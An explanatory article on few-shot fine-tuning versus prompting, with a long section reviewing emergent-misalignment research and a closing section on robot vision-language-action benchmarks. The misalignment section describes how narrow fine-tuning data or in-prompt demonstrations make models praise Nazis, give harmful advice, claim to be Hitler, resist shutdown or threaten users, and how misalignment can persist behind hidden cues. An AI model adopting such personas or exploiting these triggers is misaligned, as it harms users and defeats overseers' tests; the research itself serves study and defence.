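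Fine-tuning on one piece of code was as effective as fine-tuning on up to 100 worked examples, for models with the same preparation. The comparison leaves out the 3,000 worked examples used in that preparation, so the method saves data only when there are many procedures to teach. Code worked better than a description in ordinary language, especially in smaller models, but the researchers had to vary the wording around the code. The model was more reliable with the code in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it.

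Code that spells out a procedure was most useful when the examples were lopsided. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers based on familiar ones such as the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a given number of places along the alphabet. If nearly all the examples use a shift of 13, "move each letter by the given number" and "move each letter by 13" fit them almost equally well. Models trained on lopsided examples did worse on other shifts, while models trained on the code performed more evenly across shifts. Training on both gave the best results, with the code supplying the general rule and the examples giving practice in applying it.

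### Choosing a method

With only a handful of examples, fine-tuning and prompting differ less than is often assumed. Mosbach and colleagues found no consistent advantage for prompting with 16 examples, while Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting had some advantage with four or eight. In Bornschein and colleagues' reasoning tasks, fine-tuning was slightly behind with 30 examples and clearly ahead with about 150. Each method showed its clearest advantage with much more data, prompting with thousands of celebrity examples and fine-tuning with hundreds of strings.

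Prompting does better when a capable model has to draw new conclusions from the material. If the insurer wants answers based on its policy documents, the relevant passages should be in the prompt. A model fine-tuned on "Policy B excludes skiing" may fail when a customer asks which policies exclude skiing. Prompting also keeps more of what the model learned in pretraining, which helps unless the intended rule is unusual.

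Fine-tuning does better than prompting when there are hundreds of examples, when the inputs closely resemble those in training, when the task involves unfamiliar tokens, or when the model is small and makes poor use of a long prompt. However, it can also change the model's behaviour outside the task.

An organisation can also combine fine-tuning with prompting. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, briefly fine-tuned a model on the same few examples it would see in its prompt. They trained it to supply the answer to one example after seeing the others, and repeated this for each example and in different orders. With ten examples per task, average accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. On ARC puzzles, a model trained on each input-output pair separately, without the other examples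 in view, solved 38% fewer than one trained with them.

The choice of examples in such training prompts also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) tested this on translation and on turning questions into database queries. It found that models trained with random examples in their prompts gained little from closely related ones later. Models trained only with closely related examples copied labels more often and did worse when no close match was available. Mixing the two kinds avoided both problems.

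The insurer's six messages would give 720 different training prompts, because any of the six can be hidden and the other five can appear in 120 orders. All 720 fit the phone rule, so the insurer needs separating examples for either method. It can start with a prompt while it has only a few dozen labelled messages, and try fine-tuning once it has a few hundred.

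## Can a few narrow examples change behaviour outside the task?

The failures so far have mostly concerned the task itself, such as sorting the insurer's messages by the wrong rule, but adaptation can also change what a model does outside the task. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on old replies to customers, some of which wrongly say that the customer has no cover. The insurer might expect the model to repeat that mistake, but would hardly expect it to suggest that a customer who is short of money rob a bank.

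### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered such an effect and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws. On questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt's wording resembled a coding task.

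Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One contained secure code, and the other kept the flawed code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control contained the same flawed code, the code alone cannot explain the effect. It seems to matter that the assistant gave flawed code to people who had not asked for it.

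The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by skimming, had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

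Real data may be less dangerous than these synthetic sets. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The insurer's old replies would be closer to this human-written text than to the synthetic sets.

Models also differ in how easily they develop the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Other researchers have produced it in much smaller models using bad advice instead of code, so a size threshold found in one set of experiments may not hold in another. Wen and colleagues found that even checkpoints of a single model can react differently to the same insecure code.

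### Old bird names, and how many examples it takes

Even harmless examples can have a broad effect. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) use this result as one of their starting points in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*.

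In the same paper, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. None of the answers had to be harmful in itself. Each question asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed these 90 examples with 3,000 ordinary ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. In Dubiński and colleagues' repetition of the experiment, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for the format.

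Many of the best-known datasets are far too large to count as few-shot:

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Behaviour outside the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 6,000 | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects |
| Wrong advice in one field | 6,000 | Harmful answers on unrelated subjects |
| Answers that match Hitler's biography | 90, plus 3,000 ordinary ones | Claims to be Hitler when a question uses the format |
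| Ye and colleagues' datasets | About 150 | One of eight behaviours, such as answering as if in the 19th century |

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compiles 49 datasets from this research but experiments only with those that have at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak effect is less likely to be due to too little data. The rates found with 6,000 examples may therefore not apply to an insurer that fine-tunes on a hundred messages. But the last two rows of the table show that small datasets are not always safe. Ye and colleagues' datasets came from a search for side effects, so they show that 150 examples can cause them, but not how often an ordinary dataset of that size does.

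### A character that fits the examples

A leading explanation is that fine-tuning selects a persona, a consistent character that the model learned to imitate in pretraining. The insecure code is about as consistent with a malicious assistant as with a helpful one that has a single bad habit, so the examples are underspecified in the same way as the insurer's six messages.

The Bayesian formula makes the argument clearer. Suppose that three possible characters produce flawed code with these made-up probabilities:

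| Character | When the user has not asked for flaws | When the user wants flaws for a class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful assistant | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Helpful assistant that writes flawed code | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Malicious assistant | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the original dataset, each example multiplies the odds against the ordinary helpful assistant by 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so a few examples rule it out. The other two characters fit every example equally well, so the choice between them depends on pretraining. Pretraining text presumably contains many people who harm others in many ways, and few who are kind and honest except when they write Python. In the teaching version, all three characters fit the data equally well, so the ordinary assistant remains the most likely.

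The bird names also fit this account, since a 19th-century writer would normally use them and few modern writers are out of date only about birds.

Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, so the argument needs evidence from inside the model. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The "toxic persona" feature, as they call it, had the most control over misalignment. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them, so the feature helps to cause the misalignment.

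Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for bad answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information about how to behave than a written answer. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

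*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests that idea more directly. It identifies a persona component in a model before any fine-tuning. Removing this component from the model's internal state throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding it to a model that had not received the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

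### Distance from the examples

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account and argue that the harm spreads mainly to questions that resemble the training data, as one would expect from ordinary generalisation.

Researchers collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal state was from its average state on the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts nearer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

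The correlation of −0.73 overstates how predictable individual answers are. Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the variation, and they reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. In the three datasets of bad advice, the nearest prompts were also the most open-ended, so part of the effect may come from that open-endedness. The insecure-code data did not have this problem.

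Li and colleagues' other experiments are harder to reconcile with a simple change of persona. They rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also extracted the direction in each fine-tuned model's internal state that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the directions for medical and financial advice was 0.77, while that between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

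The two accounts overlap more than the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests. A model could learn a malicious persona and still adopt it more readily when a prompt resembles the training data. That would explain why the original insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers in coding contexts. However, the evidence counts against the stronger claim that fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a single malicious persona that behaves the same way in every context.

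The form of the training text matters as well as its subject. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified human-written documents that activated the relevant persona features. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Unlike the documents, the questions and answers show how the assistant should respond.

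### Harmful examples in a prompt

Few-shot examples in a prompt also show the assistant how to respond, and they can have a similar effect without changing the weights. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) by putting narrow sets of harmful examples in their prompts, then asking harmless questions on other subjects. With 16 examples, the models gave misaligned answers 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect appeared with as few as two examples.

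Larger models were usually more susceptible, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect them. Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between behaving safely and following the context, both of which developers train models to do. When they tested this idea, telling the models to prioritise safety reduced the misalignment, and telling them to prioritise the context increased it.

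However, these prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and presented it as a pattern to continue. An organisation needs to know which of the two causes the change in behaviour, because its prompts may include complaints, web pages and old emails that the model should read but not imitate.

### The same eight answers as demonstrations and as documents

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful text the same and changed how the prompt presented it. They used eight answers giving reckless advice on personal finance or extreme sports. One version of the prompt presented the answers as demonstrations, each after the question it answered, and ended with a new question and a space for the reply. The other version presented the same answers, word for word, as excerpts from documents for the model to consult, without the original questions.

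They did this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject, and after each set they put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The table shows the share of the model's answers that were misaligned.

| Subject of the eight answers | As demonstrations | As documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The demonstrations therefore raised the rate by 30 to 32 percentage points compared with the same text in documents. One question came from somebody who felt isolated after moving abroad. Gemini's answer after the demonstrations was to cut off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas its answer after the documents was that feeling isolated is normal and that the person could learn a few phrases of the language.

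Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 35 of the 64 questions that had no connection with money, danger or health, to test whether the model was just extending its reckless advice to related subjects. The rates hardly changed, at 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. The gap also appeared with a new set of questions and with four different prompt layouts.

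To find out which part of the presentation mattered, the researchers took one set of financial answers and presented it in several ways:

| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
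| The same log, with a request to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained both harmful content and a cue to continue it. The question-and-answer layout had no effect when the prompt included a label with an instruction not to treat the answers as the model's own. Documents, which had been harmless, had the largest effect of all once the prompt included a request to imitate them. When Liu and colleagues kept that request but replaced the reckless answers with sensible ones of the same length, the model gave no misaligned answers.

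Part of this is unsurprising, because a model that follows instructions will behave badly when told to imitate bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain the pattern. The first comparison is more revealing because neither version of that prompt told the model to imitate anything. Eight question-and-answer pairs and an empty space were enough to change its behaviour.

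With two, four or eight examples of financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 40%. It fell to 27.4% with 16 examples and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. The test used a single sequence of examples, so the decline could be due to the particular examples added later or to the longer prompt. Still, an organisation has no reason to think that using only a few examples is safe.

### Checking the judge and trying other models

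Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled which answers were misaligned. Liu and colleagues checked its labels with a human audit of 320 answers, 80 from each combination of subject and presentation. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. They agreed on 98.1%, and a third person settled the other six. Among the sampled answers after financial demonstrations, people labelled 31.3% as misaligned and Claude labelled 27.5%. For sports demonstrations, both figures were 26.3%. Of the 160 answers that followed documents, people labelled one as misaligned and Claude labelled none.

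A smaller audit of the follow-up experiments deliberately included difficult cases. One person checked 80 answers, agreed with all 14 that Claude had marked as misaligned, and found 20 more that it had missed. Claude was evidently too lenient in those experiments, so the real effects may be larger than the published ones. The audits make it very unlikely that Claude's grading errors explain the main gap.

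The gap depends on the model. In Grok 4.1, it was 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs, such as popular misconceptions. In Kimi K2.5, it was about 6 points with false beliefs and almost zero with financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but Liu and colleagues tested each with only 32 answers per condition. A model with a true misalignment rate of 5% would have about a 19% chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32 independent attempts. These results rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one.

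Models also differ in how much the source of the examples affects them. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful financial answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in the output of a software tool the assistant had called, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini's misalignment rate was 52.4% with the assistant's turns and 44.8% with the tool output. Grok's rates were 35.2% and 1.0%.

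It therefore makes sense for the insurer to separate reference material from examples the model should follow. Someone should check every old reply that goes into the prompt as a demonstration. If the model only has to look up what staff told a customer last year, the prompt can present the reply as a record. Liu and colleagues tested a similar distinction with a search system that retrieved a mixture of safe and harmful documents. On financial questions, 1.0% of Gemini's answers were unsafe when the prompt presented the documents as evidence, and 18.8% when it presented them as behaviour to follow. On sports questions, the figures were 2.6% and 54.5%.

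Anyone who can insert text into a prompt could also exploit the effect. A system message comes from the operator of the service and takes priority over what users write. In Liu and colleagues' tests, misalignment fell from between 40% and 56% to zero when the system message described the inserted text as untrusted evidence. They did not test attackers who adapt their text to get around such a message.

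### Remedies that leave a trigger

Removing bad demonstrations from a prompt ends their effect, but a fine-tuned model needs some other remedy.

Early results on removing or preventing the misalignment were encouraging. Wang and colleagues further fine-tuned the model that had learned to write insecure code, and about 200 ordinary, harmless examples completely suppressed its misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoids the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. Customers who cannot choose when to stop can lower the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. Doing so removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of task performance.

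Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a model can pass the usual tests after such treatment and still be misaligned in contexts that resemble its training data, which they call conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. These answers were not about poisoned fish, so the misalignment was still general, although it now depended on a cue.

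The table gives the rates for three remedies applied to insecure code. The cue is an instruction to write the answer as Python text in the first three rows, and a statement that the answer is for a class in the last.

| Remedy | Model | Without the cue | With the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
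| Train on 10,000 ordinary chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have users ask for flawed code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing in good data did least to remove the hidden problem because the examples were underspecified. Ordinary chats are inconsistent with an assistant that is malicious everywhere, but they are consistent with one that is malicious only when the prompt looks like code. The mixture also can't distinguish that assistant from one that merely writes bad code. The coding cue then works like the insurer's phone rule, since it perfectly predicts which kind of answer a prompt has in the training data.

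Later training on good data worked much better, removing nearly all of the misaligned behaviour. With the cue, about ten of 2,400 answers from three training runs were misaligned (0.41%), compared with roughly one without it. A trace of the behaviour can therefore survive this training.

The last row qualifies the result of the control experiment that first suggested the persona explanation. GPT-4.1 learned something harmful from flawed code even though the users in its training data had asked for flawed code. The rate with the cue was only 0.3% in GPT-4o, the model from the original study, so the original conclusion holds up reasonably well for that model.

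Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompts that makes the unwanted behaviour look like something the user requested. The line is left out when the model is used, and the behaviour should then disappear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 90 Hitler answers with the added line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When prompted without the line, seven of ten models gave their name as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the line, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without the remedy. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation line worked much better, failing only when the prompt in use closely resembled it.

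Inoculation may be safer in the form AI companies use. Anthropic uses it to train its Claude models, and according to Dubiński and colleagues, its researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. That training rewards a model for its own answers, including the reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately with a dataset of deliberate lies. Training GPT-4.1 on its own lies instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the inoculation line from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered it from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. The reasoning was usually that the user wanted a wrong answer, so a malicious character was less necessary to explain the lie.

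These remedies are still worth using because they reduce misalignment on ordinary questions, and usually also when the cue is present. But their success depends on contexts that ordinary test questions may never include, and someone who does not know which examples were bad is unlikely to guess the cue.

### Predicting the side effect from the data

Ye and colleagues built a large collection of test cases for spotting dangerous datasets before training on them. They used automated search to find sets of about 150 questions and answers that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. The eight behaviours they looked for included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and answering as if in the 19th century. The search produced 6,575 datasets that made a small Qwen3 model show one of these behaviours more often. Of these, 72% had the same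 effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion weights.

The researchers then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the side effect from the list of eight. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several behaviours and any counted as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%.

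That comparison overstates the model's ability. When the model missed the behaviour that the search had aimed for, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study happened to cause. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have beaten the human experts. On the stricter test of naming the intended behaviour, the model scored 57% and the experts 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. The model's advantage is therefore real, but it still missed the intended behaviour in more than four cases out of ten, even when choosing from a short list that included it.

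The datasets came from a search that favoured surprising side effects, so ordinary data should be easier to judge. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. But an organisation has no list of eight possibilities to choose from. Anthropic did not foresee that a dataset meant to teach business skills would make Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. According to Ye and colleagues, the company traced the dishonesty to that dataset only after releasing the model.

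## Do robots taught from a few demonstrations learn the task or the scene?

Robots can also learn a task from a few dozen demonstrations, which are recordings of someone guiding a robot arm through it. The model trained on them is usually a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and produces movements.

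### From an instruction to a movement

Most of these models start as vision-language models, pretrained on pictures and text from the internet. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to make such a model move a robot. OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion weights, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicts a step much as it would a word. Others, such as π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, add a second network that generates the movements as continuous numbers. A movement typically specifies how far the gripper should travel, how it should turn, and whether it should open or close. The arm carries out a short series of movements, then the model receives new images and produces the next series.

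Fine-tuning works as it does for text, except that it makes the demonstrator's movement, a, more probable given the camera image, v, and the instruction, ℓ.

The most widely used test is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Developers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks:

- **Goal:** ten different goals in the same scene.
- **Object:** putting a named item in a basket, with a different arrangement of items for each task.
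- **Spatial:** the same goal every time, with objects starting in different places.
- **Long:** tasks with several steps.

The recent model π0 averages 94.1% across the four suites, and its successor π0.5 averages 96.9%. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with barely visible differences in where the objects start.

### Which changes make the robots fail

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the tests at a time. The table averages the benchmark's published percentage success rates over the four suites, using the figures reproduced in *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026).

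| What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Positions of objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| The task itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The original OpenVLA averages only 76.5% on the unchanged tests, so the first column probably describes its improved successor, OpenVLA-OFT.

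The models performed well when objects looked different or instructions were reworded, but failed almost completely when objects changed places or the task was new. New surroundings had inconsistent effects. On a different table, OpenVLA still scored 98% on the Goal tasks but 0% on the Object tasks.

In the position test, which swaps objects, Zhou and colleagues put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing usually stood, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air. It also carried out its usual task when given the nonsense instruction "fdsgfdsgsd".

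The results for new tasks are less reliable. The benchmark's software takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. Some robots may therefore have received the old instruction and been marked wrong for following it. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which published results this affected. They cite a re-evaluation of π0.5, posted in an online discussion, in which the model scored 4% on new tasks with the old instructions and 26% with the correct ones. The same fault could have hidden failures on reworded instructions, but π0.5 still scored 96% when it received them.

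### When the scene gives away the instruction

A robot can do well on the original tests without reading the instruction if the scene already shows which task it is. In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the Object suite to guess the instruction from a single random frame of a demonstration. The remaining uncertainty about the instruction, H(ℓ | v), was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. Without the frame, the uncertainty for ten equally common instructions would be log 10, or about 2.3 using natural logarithms.

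The information that the image and instruction together provide about the movement has two parts:

I(a; v, ℓ) = I(a; v) + I(a; ℓ | v).

The second part is what the words add beyond the image. It is at most H(ℓ | v), which is almost zero here, so a model that ignores the words can fit the demonstrations almost as well as one that uses them. Like the insurer's six messages, the demonstrations are consistent with two rules, "do what the instruction says" and "do what this scene usually calls for".

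The measurement may overstate how much the scene reveals at the start of a task, because late frames in a demonstration can show the gripper already holding the right object.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested what robots do when given a familiar starting scene with an instruction from a different task that is also possible there. On the Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the tasks, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. On the Object suite, it did so at most 1% of the time and almost always performed the scene's usual task. A single version trained on all four suites showed the same contrast, so whether a model follows instructions can depend on the scene.

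Models do not always ignore the instruction, though. On Object, π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 28% of attempts, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The older π0 also relied on the scene to some extent. Given a generic instruction such as "do something" instead of the original, it succeeded 43.4% of the time on Object and 2.2% on Goal, according to *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

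These comparisons fit the explanation, but a deliberate attempt to create the shortcut failed. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of every training image. Each task had its own colour, so the square identified the task perfectly. The model still followed conflicting instructions 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a model trained without squares. The researchers suggest that OpenVLA had already learned to use instructions in its earlier training, so it did not have to learn the squares.

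Each object stood in nearly the same place in all 50 demonstrations, so "grasp the salad dressing" and "grasp whatever is here" fitted the demonstrations equally well. This may explain why the robot failed when objects were moved. Inferring the task from the scene instead of the instruction does not explain those failures, because the robot still had to do the usual task with the usual objects.

π0.5 seems to do something in between. On Object, Singh and Kanjilal moved the target by increasing distances along one axis of the table. π0.5 succeeded 91% of the time at 7 centimetres, about 60% at 14 and 10.5% at 28. A robot that only replayed a memorised path would presumably have missed an object 14 centimetres away, so π0.5 must adjust to what it sees, though only within a limited range.

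### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested a wider range of changes. The results below are average losses from their initial experiments, which covered ten models.

| What changed | Average loss of success (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Camera position or angle | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 |
| Noise in the image | 40 |
| Layout of objects | 30 |
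| Lighting | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 |
| Background | 23 |

When the camera is fixed, an object's position in the image predicts the correct action as well as its position on the table does. Demonstrations recorded this way do not teach the model to distinguish the two, which may explain why performance drops so much when the camera is moved.

Layout changes did less harm here than in LIBERO-PRO, probably because they include adding objects to the table, which several models handled well. Rewording the instructions did more harm, perhaps because the new versions were deliberately more complicated. Some of the models' tolerance of new wording is misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed when Fei and colleagues removed the instructions.

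The final benchmark has 10,030 test tasks. OpenVLA succeeded on 15.6% of them, π0 on 53.6% and OpenVLA-OFT on 69.6%. Some of this spread comes from differences in camera input. OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with the gripper. A version without it scored 55.8% overall. When the main camera moved, that version scored only 10.4%, while the version with both cameras scored 56.4%.

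### Rearranging the demonstrations

The most direct fix is to provide demonstrations in which the objects move. Recording thousands of new ones would take a lot of work, so Singh and Kanjilal generated them from LIBERO's existing recordings.

They split each recording into phases, such as grasping and placing, and linked each phase to the object involved. They then placed the objects at random positions and angles and moved the gripper's path along with them. If T describes a position and orientation, and a prime marks the new scene, the calculation is

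T′(gripper) = T′(object) · T(object)⁻¹ · T(gripper).

The last two terms describe the gripper's position relative to the object in the original recording. The first applies that relationship to the object's new position. If a bottle is now 10 centimetres to the left, the grasping movement also shifts 10 centimetres left. The software ran each new recording in the simulator and kept it only if the task succeeded.

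The researchers also moved tasks to other rooms and tables, and used a language model to write 20 paraphrases of each instruction. This produced 132,610 training recordings, or about 1,020 per task instead of 50. Their model, RageVLA, also has a separate vision component that gives it a list of the objects and their positions.

The smaller version of RageVLA, with 0.21 billion weights, averaged 72% on LIBERO-PRO, while π0.5, with 3.3 billion, averaged 53%. RageVLA scored 59% with changed positions, 52% on new tasks and 86% in new surroundings. But on the Goal suite, it did slightly worse than π0.5 with changed positions, at 36% against 38%. It also did slightly worse on that suite's new tasks when π0.5 received the correct instructions.

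RageVLA uses the positions it receives. When the researchers shuffled these positions but left the camera images unchanged, its success rate on the original Object layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Shuffling would not have affected a robot that replayed memorised movements. RageVLA also succeeded 86.5% of the time when they moved the target 28 centimetres along the axis on which π0.5 succeeded 10.5% of the time.

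The researchers changed both the training data and the model but did not test each change separately, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They also report only one training run.

### Better generalisation, or training closer to the test?

Singh and Kanjilal say they took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO. But their random placement could produce any of its swapped layouts, so a swapped layout is a new input of a familiar kind for RageVLA and a distribution shift for a robot trained on the original demonstrations. RageVLA's result is real progress on a task where objects move, but it is little evidence of how the model handles changes that the training data did not include. The researchers didn't vary the objects' colours or textures, and with new-looking objects RageVLA scored 72%, well below π0.5's 96%.

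Fei and colleagues used the software behind their LIBERO-Plus benchmark to make more than 20,000 varied training recordings. Further training on these raised the overall success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with changed camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Anyone comparing the 79.5% with another model's score needs to know whether that model also trained on varied recordings.

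Some newer systems have reached similar scores without such training. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Shi, Zhao and colleagues trained a model only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations. Their method stores parts of the model's internal computation from successful attempts and reuses them in similar situations. The model scored 77.3% on LIBERO-Plus, 4.1 points more than a comparable model without the stored material. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another model, ABot-M0, scored 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus with no additional training.

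These results are better evidence of generalisation, because the models were not trained on the altered scenes. But developers can still favour designs that happen to do well on a public benchmark, and broader pretraining may have helped. ABot-M0 also loses almost 17 points when the scenes change.

How a model represents movement also affects how well it generalises. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses its movements relative to a frame of reference chosen from its visual input, instead of in fixed coordinates. Its largest improvements were with changed camera views, where it scored 69.7%, and changed starting poses, where it scored 66.0%. It improved less with reworded instructions, as one would expect from a change that affects only the movements.

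A new design may not be enough when a model can learn the demonstrations while mostly ignoring the instructions. Xu and colleagues built a model that first learns which movements are possible in a scene, then learns to choose among them using the instruction. On LIBERO-PRO's version of the Object suite, it succeeded on only 10% of new tasks, which the researchers attribute to the small variety of instructions in LIBERO. With extra pretraining, it reached 21% when objects changed places, compared with 17% for π0.5.

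The results were much better in another simulation, where the robots first trained on 10,000 recordings with varied objects, layouts and camera views. A single further demonstration of each new task then raised π0.5's success rate with unfamiliar objects from 38% to 82%, and that of Xu and colleagues' own model from 56% to 80%. When the surroundings were new as well, their model reached 66%, while π0.5 failed to learn properly from the one demonstration. So very few examples can be enough when earlier training has covered much of the variation.

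Another approach is to have a language model write a program for each task. Singh and Kanjilal report that one such system, ASPIRE, does very well on LIBERO-PRO's changed positions and new tasks. ASPIRE tests and corrects its programs on practice layouts. This took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task with the two most successful language models. ASPIRE also receives depth information and uses its own test layouts, so its scores are not directly comparable with RageVLA's.

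### Physical robots

LIBERO, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus are all simulations, so their results don't show how often a physical robot would fail. RageVLA has not run on a physical robot. Its vision component learned from exact object positions that the simulator supplied, and a real robot would need another source for those positions.

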